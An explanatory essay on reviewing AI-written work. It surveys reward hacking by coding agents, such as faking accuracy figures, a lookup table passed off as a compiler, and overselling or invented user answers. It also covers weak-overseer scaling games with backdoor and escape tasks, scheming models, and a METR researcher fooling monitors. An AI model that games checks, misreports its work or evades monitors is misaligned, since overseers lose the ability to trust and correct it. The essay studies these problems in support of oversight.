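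By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers changed the code in response to 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The seven-point difference could mean that its comments on AI-written code are less often right, or that people who give a job to an agent consider the comments less carefully. A code change is also an imperfect sign that the comment was correct, because developers sometimes give in to a reviewer to get their pull request accepted.

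To compare the effort of reviewing code with the effort of writing it, the team collected serious bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and the authors had confirmed. They then varied how many tokens the new reviewer could use on each change (tokens are the small units of text that models read and write). The reviewer found a large share of the bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the agent had used to write the code, and a higher limit mostly reduced false alarms. But when the team lowered the limit, the detection rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

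This is good evidence that checking can take little effort for bugs that AI reviewers can find. It cannot settle the objection about hidden faults, because the test contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had already caught. The author and the reviewer are also the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs, and those bugs would never have entered the test. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is limited, and they monitor whether the model learns to write code that gets past its own review.

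### What a proof checker settles

A reviewer who uses a proof assistant such as Lean does not have to judge the reasoning. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A fairly small program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the earlier steps and the axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. This checking requires no mathematical talent, but the program will reject any invalid step, however brilliant the author, unless it has a bug.

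A proof checker can only check the theorem that the author wrote down. Suppose someone promises a program that sorts lists, and proves in Lean that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. A reviewer needs to understand sorting to notice that this requirement is missing, but doesn't need to follow the proof.

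The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much work can remain after Lean has accepted a proof. According to a report in a Chinese science newspaper, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI verified the result in Lean and then asked Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist, to lead the work of understanding, checking and publishing it. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version they received "completely unreadable", and the team prepared a clearer one before releasing anything. They plan to produce a proof that people can read in full, and to hold review meetings online by the end of 2026 and in person in 2027. This work is much closer to Google's requirement that another engineer can understand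 a change than to a search for bugs.

Szeider checked whether the formal theorem in Lean was the intended one and found that it was, except that its time limit is weaker than the one in the paper's main theorem. Both limits grow more slowly than any exponential, so either is enough to refute the hypothesis, but Lean did not verify the paper's main theorem exactly as written.

The second case is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists in a mathematically precise sense. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross, who reported on it in a series of statements. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write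 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid.

The committee compared the definitions and the statement of the problem with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and compared the formal version with the informal one, as Douglas and colleagues had explained early in November. It found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Nobody on the committee had been able to prove the result, but its members knew the theory well enough to say what a proof would have to show.

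Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction rests on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who first had the ideas in it. Many mathematicians and physicists disliked that the committee had withheld the material during its review. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. But it decided that the physics community should set such a rule, and on 25 November it released everything it had, with a warning that it had not yet assessed the remaining proofs.

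A reader of a formal proof also needs to check its axioms, its assumptions and whether the formal statement is right. Rute (2025) warned fellow Lean users that an AI might add an axiom to prove its theorem, and that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The AI might also exploit a quirk of Lean, for example by placing contradictory assumptions just before the theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction. Such tricks had been rare so far, and a tool meant to catch them was still at an early stage. In Poiroux and Chou (2025), an exchange about an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, Chou asked how the developers knew that the formal statements were right. Poiroux answered that people had checked the critical ones by hand and had reworded the informal versions where the agent had translated them wrongly.

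These checks are far shorter than 1,147 pages, and they stay about the same length however difficult the proof is. Machine-checked proof is therefore the best example of how a reviewer can judge work beyond their own ability. It works only if someone can write down exactly what the work should achieve.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, who worked on CriticGPT, distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results a machine can check, from fuzzy ones, whose results need judgement. Proving a given theorem in Lean is crisp, and so is solving a programming competition problem, where hidden tests check whether the program works. Deciding whether an essay is insightful or an experiment is worth running is fuzzy.

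Some safety researchers have listed writing the code for an experiment among the crisp tasks. An argument against this from August 2026 is that matching code to a specification is itself a fuzzy task. Competition programming is crisp because somebody wrote the tests beforehand, and most software has nothing comparable. A specification may require a program to be secure and fast without settling how much speed to give up for security. Programmers also discover requirements as they work. For example, they may not think about the hour that repeats when daylight saving time ends until a calendar program handles it wrong, and then somebody has to decide what the program should have done.

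Research code is particularly prone to this problem. Suppose an agent writes the code for experiments on training methods, and a bug in the scoring favours one method. The automatic tests pass because they check that data flows through the program correctly, not that the score means what the researcher thinks it means. The researcher sees one method doing well and reports it. If the bug had made her favourite method look bad, she would probably have looked for the reason. People investigate disappointing results more readily than pleasing ones, so the errors that remain tend to be those that produce the results researchers hoped for.

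Waiting to fix errors until later experiments fail or users complain is often good enough for a calendar. It is much riskier when the first visible sign of an error could be a disaster, as when a mistaken result leads a company to release a dangerous system. This approach also removes only the errors that show up in what developers monitor.

The argument is persuasive about unwritten requirements, but much of code review involves crisp questions that tests can settle, such as whether a function returns the right total or an old feature still works. Competent engineers also know how to review the fuzzy parts. They have always read code with its users' needs in mind, which doesn't require superhuman ability, though they may lack the time to do it.

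### Achiam's proposal and Byrnes's reply

If so much depends on specifications, developers could try to write better ones. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment in early 2026, argued on Twitter in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough to make advanced AI safe. He thought rejecting them wholesale was a serious mistake. In 2022 he called for "hundreds of pages of documentation" setting out how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error would be acceptable.

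Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied by describing what those practices require. He had worked for years at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, though he did not work on those projects. Engineers on such projects know exactly what a device has to do and in what conditions. They use models to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, then compare the predictions with large amounts of test data. Unexpected measurements are a warning that they have misunderstood something, even when the device works.

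The same engineers separate verification, which compares the code with the specification, from validation, which compares the specification with what people need. In the Yang–Mills case, Lean did the verification and the committee did the validation.

Byrnes argues that neither the specification nor the understanding exists for artificial general intelligence. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must report a quantity and how much noise is acceptable. But nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for founding Amazon and later running a cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not yet exist. An AI system able to found and run such a company would be valuable because it worked out for itself what to do.

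Byrnes doubts that it is enough for developers to specify what the system must not do, such as breaking the law. He thinks a clever system that follows the letter of such rules will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, he argues, "Don't do bad things" would serve as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to guarantee either. He also argues that testing each slightly more capable system in safe conditions before moving on to the next would not be enough, because at some point the systems will have opportunities that no safe test can reproduce.

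He still calls the engineers' methods the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in a new situation. He wants developers to reach that standard eventually, perhaps by specifying a system's motives instead of its actions, but he complains that AI companies are nowhere near it and mostly do not try.

The two positions differ more on future systems than on present ones. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT already consists of writing long specifications of how the model should behave, for example when someone asks for medical advice. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, and hoped that larger systems would benefit. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. He accepted that a language model might do a specific thing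 correctly 99.99 percent of the time in familiar conditions, but doubted that it would be as reliable in unfamiliar ones.

Code review falls between the two, since it has never needed a complete specification. The calendar's reviewer knows what people use calendars for, so he can ask about an hour that no document mentions. But he can do this only because the calendar's purpose is simple and he shares it. For an agent that fixes bugs, Achiam's advice seems sound, and developers are partly following it. But someone reviewing an agent that ran a company might read every decision it made and still not know whether those decisions were good.

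### Measuring weaker overseers of stronger models

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). One such method pairs a person with a model, and *Confirmation bias* notes that the benefit varies greatly with the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much weaker than the system an overseer can be and still succeed.

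They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch something, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Language models of different abilities played each role. Engels and colleagues gave every model a score for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. The Guard's chance of winning is

P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' scores at that game. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They then compared these scores with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, as a rough measure of general ability.

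One of the four games was close to code review. The Houdini had to hide a "backdoor" in a short program so that it passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the Houdini had chosen. The Guard then read the program with its comments removed and decided whether it was suspicious. More capable Houdinis won more often, and their results improved faster with general ability than the Guards' did. This was because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, those written by more capable models were no harder to detect, at least in this range of ability. Engels and colleagues caution that their backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

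In the debate game, the judge was also a model and played the Guard. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, but more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions. In Mafia, where a group has to identify the secret killer among its players, more capable models did better in both roles, but Guard performance improved faster. In the third game, a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its developer, only Guard performance improved with capability.

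Many developers hope to oversee very capable systems through a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. This works only if every check succeeds. Suppose that skill at checking and skill at evading checks both equal general ability, and that the final system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer. A single check succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two checks across gaps of 200 points succeed 24 percent of the time each, but both succeed only 6 percent of the time, which is worse than the single check. Now suppose that checking is easier than evading, which gives each checker a 400-point bonus. One check then succeeds 50 percent of the time, a chain of two 58 percent, and a chain of three 56 percent. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that the checker already has.

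Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success in their own games across a gap of 400 points, using the best chain length. It was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for backdoors and 9.4 percent for the escape. Even the debate result is not reassuring, because a judge who tossed a coin between the two sides would be right half the time. By contrast, nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year.

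These percentages come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results of single games, and nobody has run the actual chains. The models were also from GPT-4o's generation, far behind those of late 2026. A Houdini plays to win, whereas an honest author who makes a mistake is not trying to hide it. The figures are therefore better evidence about the danger of wrong aims than about ordinary bugs, which a weaker reviewer should find easier to catch.

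## What changes when the author is trained to pass review

### Honest mistakes, overselling and hidden aims

Few authors set out to evade review. Much of what people complain about in AI agents is that they make their work look better than it is, which falls somewhere between deliberate evasion and an honest mistake.

Suppose three engineers repair the calendar program, and all three versions still mishandle the hour that repeats when the clocks go back in autumn. Anna never thought of that hour. Ben thought of it, didn't test it, and wrote "all cases tested" in the description of his change. Carl put the fault there on purpose, for reasons unrelated to calendars.

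A reviewer would need to treat the three differently even if their diffs were identical. Anna's description helps the reviewer, because if she is unsure about time zones she will probably say so. Ben's description draws attention away from the weak spots, but if the reviewer asks whether he tested the repeated hour, he may well admit that he didn't, since he only wanted to get the change accepted. Carl will have an answer ready. He also has a reason to do excellent work on every change but one, so his good record should do little to reassure the reviewer.

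Ordinary code review assumes good faith, so it suits Anna. It catches some of Ben's overselling, because the tests run whether or not he says he ran them. Companies mostly use other measures against people like Carl, such as restricted access and audits.

The same agent can behave like Anna on one task and like Ben on the next. Which behavior a reviewer sees depends partly on what keeps the author honest.

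### What keeps people honest before any review

*Holding AI Accountable*, a blog post about using AI for serious work, argues that formal review catches only the mistakes that remain despite a great deal of informal pressure to avoid them. A junior analyst knows that her name is on the work and that her manager will read it. A colleague may happen to notice something odd, or a client may spot a wrong number in a meeting. If people keep finding her mistakes, she will miss her next promotion or lose her job.

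Engineers work under similar pressures. In some fields, careless engineers can also lose their licence or face a lawsuit. Most engineers want the product to work, and they remember the failures they have caused.

A model has no career, no licence, no money that a court could take, and no memory of past mistakes beyond what people give it. Reputation is less clear-cut, because customers can abandon a model that performs badly. That gives its developer a reason to improve it, but the pressure reaches the model only through training. An engineer who submits an agent's code under her own name also risks her reputation, so she has a good reason to read the code first. A shared purpose is the easiest of these to replace, since developers can try to train a model to act as if it cared whether the work is good.

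People are not a high standard in every respect, because the pressures that make an analyst careful also give her a reason to hide her mistakes. Employees tell managers what they want to hear, and may be better than current models at not getting caught. A model has no bonus to protect, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing whoever judged its work, far more often than any employer rewards a person.

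### How approval can favour hidden faults

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of work that score well, whether the scores come from tests, another model or a person. If the scorer can be wrong, training favours whatever the scorer approves, including work with faults that the scorer misses.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 800 are sound, 100 have an obvious flaw and 100 have a hidden one. The approver accepts all the sound work and catches half of the flawed work, 90 pieces with an obvious flaw and 10 with a hidden one. If training then leads the model to produce each kind of work in proportion to the approvals that kind received, the next 1,000 pieces will include about 889 sound ones, 11 with an obvious flaw and still 100 with a hidden one.

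After the author's training, the share of work with flaws has fallen from 20 to 11 percent. But the approver, whose skill hasn't changed, now catches only 18 percent of the flaws. After the author has another round of training, the approver catches 11 percent. Anyone who measured her detection rate before the author was trained would badly overestimate the protection she gives afterwards.

In this example honest work still wins, because the approver accepts all of it. On hard tasks that may not happen. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the approver catches a cheat, such as a made-up result. If she rejects honest failures, training favours cheating whenever

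d < 1 − s

If honest attempts succeed 95 percent of the time, the reviewer only has to catch more than 5 percent of cheats to make honesty the better strategy. If they succeed 20 percent of the time, she has to catch more than 80 percent. Suppose she catches only half in this second case, and 1 percent of the first attempts are cheats. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of cheating by 2.5, and after five rounds about half of all attempts are cheats.

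Real training is more complicated. Honest attempts succeed more often as the model learns, and developers look for cheats and penalise them. But the model can still learn to cheat without intending to, if it happens to find a few cheats that get past the approver.

Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning makes it more common. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or building a small prediction model, and recorded every command. The tasks could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. In one, the program that accepted submissions checked that a report contained three accuracy figures but never opened the prediction model. An agent read that program, made up plausible figures, and submitted them with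 an empty file in place of the prediction model.

That agent was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. This fits the mechanism, but the two models differ in all their training after the base model, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Reinforcement learning also does not always lead to cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were trained with reinforcement learning and other methods, and neither took a shortcut on the standard tasks.

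Thaman made shortcuts harder to use by restricting access to the grader's files and making the checks stricter. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

### How often agents game their tests

If models learn in training when cheating is worthwhile, they should cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman made the tasks harder while leaving the same shortcuts available, and all 13 models cheated more. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8 percent, though the second increase is too small to be significant on its own. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports on five models playing three puzzle games, including Wordle, in which they could find a hidden solution or exploit a bug. Most of the models cheated more often as the puzzles became harder. The models may have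 learned this in training, or they may have tried a shortcut when they ran out of other ideas.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested agents on much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and a set of tests that it can run as often as it likes, each covering a single feature. Hidden tests then combine those features as a real user would, without adding any requirement. The measure is

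gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Larger programs had larger gaps, and among the worst runs the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. But size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

In one task the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software that managed the search chose the lookup program because it had the highest visible score. No model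 was being trained here, but the selection worked the same way as it does in training.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often the agent had built each feature separately, and the features failed when used together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, though they accept that the agent was not deliberately cheating in this case. An honest engineer who tested one feature at a time could have written the same database. So the gap is better evidence that visible test results overstate the quality of the work than that agents intend to deceive.

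More thorough visible tests helped only sometimes. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but more thorough tests widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. These results support StrongDM's practice of keeping some of its scenarios where its agents cannot rewrite them.

METR reviews the runs behind its time horizons for cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), on tasks that take a person more than eight hours, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in some other way in at least 16 percent of the runs that appeared to succeed. The share of all runs is smaller, but the share of apparent successes is what matters to a user deciding whether to believe one.

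In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. This made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure, because the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
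| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Someone who trusted the automatic scores would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could do nearly seven weeks of work on its own, while METR's usual method gave about a day and a half. METR adds that a model's cheating rate may also depend on how the prompts and tasks are worded. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it.

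### Overselling in everyday use

These researchers could count cheating because they had hidden tests or full records of what the agents did, but users often have neither. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long research and programming jobs, they often stopped early and reported that they had finished, relaxed requirements they could not meet, or left a failed step out of their summary.

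In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model wrote that the old versions "remain for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the rewrite, it said that it hadn't.

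Greenblatt doubts that the models have a coherent hidden goal or intend sabotage. He thinks it more likely that training gave them a collection of habits that make work look successful, because graders rewarded appearances when the work was hard to check. His evidence for this cause is indirect. The problems were worst on work that a program cannot easily mark, and the parts that the models skipped tended to be difficult ones where a failure would not be obvious.

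Separate AI reviewers helped, but the authors' write-ups often misled them. Some reviewers missed a cheat even though their instructions described that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more. The nurses who shared a calculation before the second check had a similar problem, because a reviewer who starts from the author's account is not independent of it. Greenblatt got better results by telling reviewers to distrust the write-up and what kind of cheating to look for. He estimated that measures tailored to his own projects solved about 80 percent of one problem and 50 percent of another.

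This is largely Greenblatt's own experience, and he says the way he works makes such problems more common. He gives models tasks that are near the limit of their ability and often hard to check, and he leaves the models to run for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, followed up on his observations by looking for similar behaviour in 8,600 real sessions. Some came from Transluce's staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. Claude Opus 5 read each transcript and judged whether the agent had oversold its work, meaning that its messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture even though the agent had the information to give an accurate one. GPT-5.6 Sol then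 argued the opposite side in every case Opus 5 called severe.

Transluce found overselling in 34.7 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 5.7 percent of 3,627 of its own. In a mild case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it had seen only a redirect to the login page. In a severe case, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent invented an answer to each question and saved them all as the user's decisions. Severe cases occurred in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's. The study also found agents weakening the review of their own work, but less often.

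The 34.7 percent figure includes sessions in which the agent overstated one minor point, even if it corrected itself later, so it is not the share of sessions in which an agent lied. Nobody has applied the same standard to human programmers, who also tell colleagues that something works before they have tried it. But the count may be too low, because Transluce found omissions hard to detect. The judge also came from the same developer as the agents in most SWE-chat sessions and may have shared some of their blind spots. The two sets differ in users, tasks and models, and the study cannot show which of these explains the sixfold difference.

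Epoch AI found overselling in research too. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

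### Whether newer models are more honest

Newer models often cheat less on a fixed test. In Thaman's experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took shortcuts 3.9 percent of the time, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never did on standard tasks. More capable models had smaller gaps on SpecBench. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible tasks when it had no instructions about cheating, compared with 45 percent for earlier Opus models.

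Other results are less encouraging. Greenblatt points out that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when clearly instructed not to, much like earlier models. In Thaman's tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated more than the older o1, and o4-mini more than o3-mini. GPT-5.6 Sol, which set METR's record for detected cheating, is newer than all of them.

Developers also try to train for honesty directly. In "character training", they reward a model for traits such as honesty. In "inoculation prompting", they tell the model during training that exploiting a weak test is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. Greenblatt thinks these methods have not been enough for the problems he saw. A grader who cannot tell whether a report is accurate may still reward one that merely sounds frank.

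Detecting the problem is a partial success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* relays METR's view that OpenAI finding and reporting the cheating was reassuring, because it suggests the company could also catch something worse.

A falling rate of cheating on old tests does not necessarily mean less cheating in use, because people give better models harder work. So in April, Greenblatt made predictions about tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problems would be much smaller within a year and a 45 percent chance that they would be almost gone. But he expected something similar to persist in work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. Both models in Epoch's October test are newer than the ones he used, and both still oversold their results.

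### When the aims themselves may be wrong

Overselling is more than an honest mistake, but an agent can do it with no goal beyond getting its current task approved. METR similarly found, in a wider collection of incidents from AI companies and its own tests, that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that a model in one of its tests in July 2026 attacked a real software project.

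This record does not rule out that some models have aims of their own. In one possible future, which Greenblatt calls "Easyland", training works well and the models are not scheming. In another, "Lurkville", they are scheming but waiting for a better moment. The two look alike until someone catches a model scheming, and tests may not distinguish them either if a model can recognise a test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which also tests models for safety, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

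In the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic tells Claude to generally put safety first when Claude's aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives this kind of uncertainty as a reason, since current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The rule therefore covers both readings of the argument, and a model could accept it without believing that its own values are bad.

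The reasoning resembles insurance. Let q be the chance that a model's aims are wrong, d the chance that its overseers notice in time, L the loss they would then prevent, and C the cost of oversight when the aims are fine. Oversight is worth having when

q × d × L > (1 − q) × C

If q is 1 percent and the overseers would notice half the time, L has to be about 200 times C. That ratio is hard to reach for a calendar program but easy to reach for an agent that controls a company's servers. Someone could object that the overseers may be poor judges. In that case, d is small, and C grows as they block more good decisions by a model that knows better.

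Anthropic's approach relies on training to make Claude accept oversight, which is a weakness because flaws in training are the reason for wanting oversight. A model that had only learned to look cooperative could pass the same tests as one that was cooperative, so developers also need controls that work whatever the model's aims are.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for controls of this kind in October 2026. According to The Next Web, he said companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. A draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used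 the draft in training.

"Compromised" adds a possibility that Anna, Ben and Carl leave out. An attacker could take control of an honest agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads, and the agent would then pursue the attacker's aims. Treating a model as an insider doesn't require deciding whether it is honest. Banks likewise limit what their most trusted employees can do alone, and few of those employees take the limits as an accusation.

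Such controls can also fail. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard to do, because the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models work through hard tasks in ordinary language, so a monitor can read their reasoning, whereas a code reviewer can't read a colleague's thoughts.

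Reading the reasoning doesn't catch everything. Among models whose reasoning Thaman could see, 28 percent of the cheating episodes included no explicit justification. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If developers began rewarding reasoning that a monitor approves of, training would favour whatever the monitor accepts, as it does with the work itself.

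## What happens when output grows faster than reviewers

Every check described so far takes human time or computation for each piece of work. A coding agent can write changes faster than people can read them. A more reliable agent eases this problem only if its error rate falls faster than its output rises.

### More work with fewer errors

Suppose a team submits 100 changes a week, of which 10 are flawed, and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the flaws. Four flawed changes get into the product each week. The team then adopts an agent that triples its output and halves its error rate. Of 300 changes a week, 15 are now flawed, half as many again as before. In general,

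flaws that get through each week = N × p × (1 − d)

where N is the number of changes, and p and d are again the flawed share and the detection rate. What happens next depends on what the team does about reviewing.

| | Changes accepted per week | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 4 |
| Three times as much reviewing | 300 | 6 |
| The same reviewing, and the team accepts 200 changes unread | 300 | 12 |
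| The same reviewing, and 200 changes wait | 100 | 2 |

Even the team that triples its reviewing lets more flaws through than before. To get back to four missed flaws a week, its reviewers would have to raise the share they catch to 73 percent while reading three times as much. Making changes wait for review halves the number of flaws, but the team then gains no output from the agent and has 2,000 changes in the queue after ten weeks.

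A queue can become long even when the reviewers can just about keep up. If changes arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives

average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time keeps a change waiting for four review times on average. If 12.5 percent more changes arrive, she is busy 90 percent of the time and the wait rises to nine review times.

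### How much code AI now writes

Some of the most extreme figures come from Anthropic's stock-market listing documents. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

A hypothetical engineer who contributed 50 lines of code a day in 2024 would now contribute 2,250. At the pace of Fagan's inspectors, a reviewer would need 15 hours to read one day's code. Even at 500 lines an hour, which is faster than Cohen advised, it would take four and a half hours. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since an agent may write far more of them than a person would for the same job, but a reviewer who reads everything still has to read the extra lines.

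Other companies report lower shares. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

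People can still be involved in most code changes when AI writes most of the code. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. An engineer might write none of the code for a change but still spend a good deal of time describing it, rejecting two versions and accepting a third.

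Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said in June that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more. O'Reilly reports that the bottlenecks are now verification, code review and security.

### What companies got from the extra code

The most detailed evidence on what happens to reviewing comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses records from Jellyfish, a service that companies use to track their engineering teams' work. The records cover code submissions, calendars and Jira, a tool in which teams list tasks ("issues") and mark them as resolved once the work is in use.

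Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of AI agents by comparing companies that adopted them at different times. Suppose one company adopts agents in January and a similar one in October. Between December and June, weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 150 at the first company and from 100 to 115 at the second. The second company's growth is an estimate of how much the first would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect is 35 pull requests a week. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

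The design assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials take, which has little to do with how fast a company is growing. The assumption would fail if, say, companies that were about to expand also hurried through those steps.

The paper's November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) describes the paper's main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

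| After a company adopts AI agents | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and reviews took 58.5 percent longer. The companies' finished work grew by less than half as much as their pull requests. In the August version of the paper, Chen and Stratton tested whether this was because engineers with agents take on bigger tasks, so that each resolved issue represents more work. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had grown.

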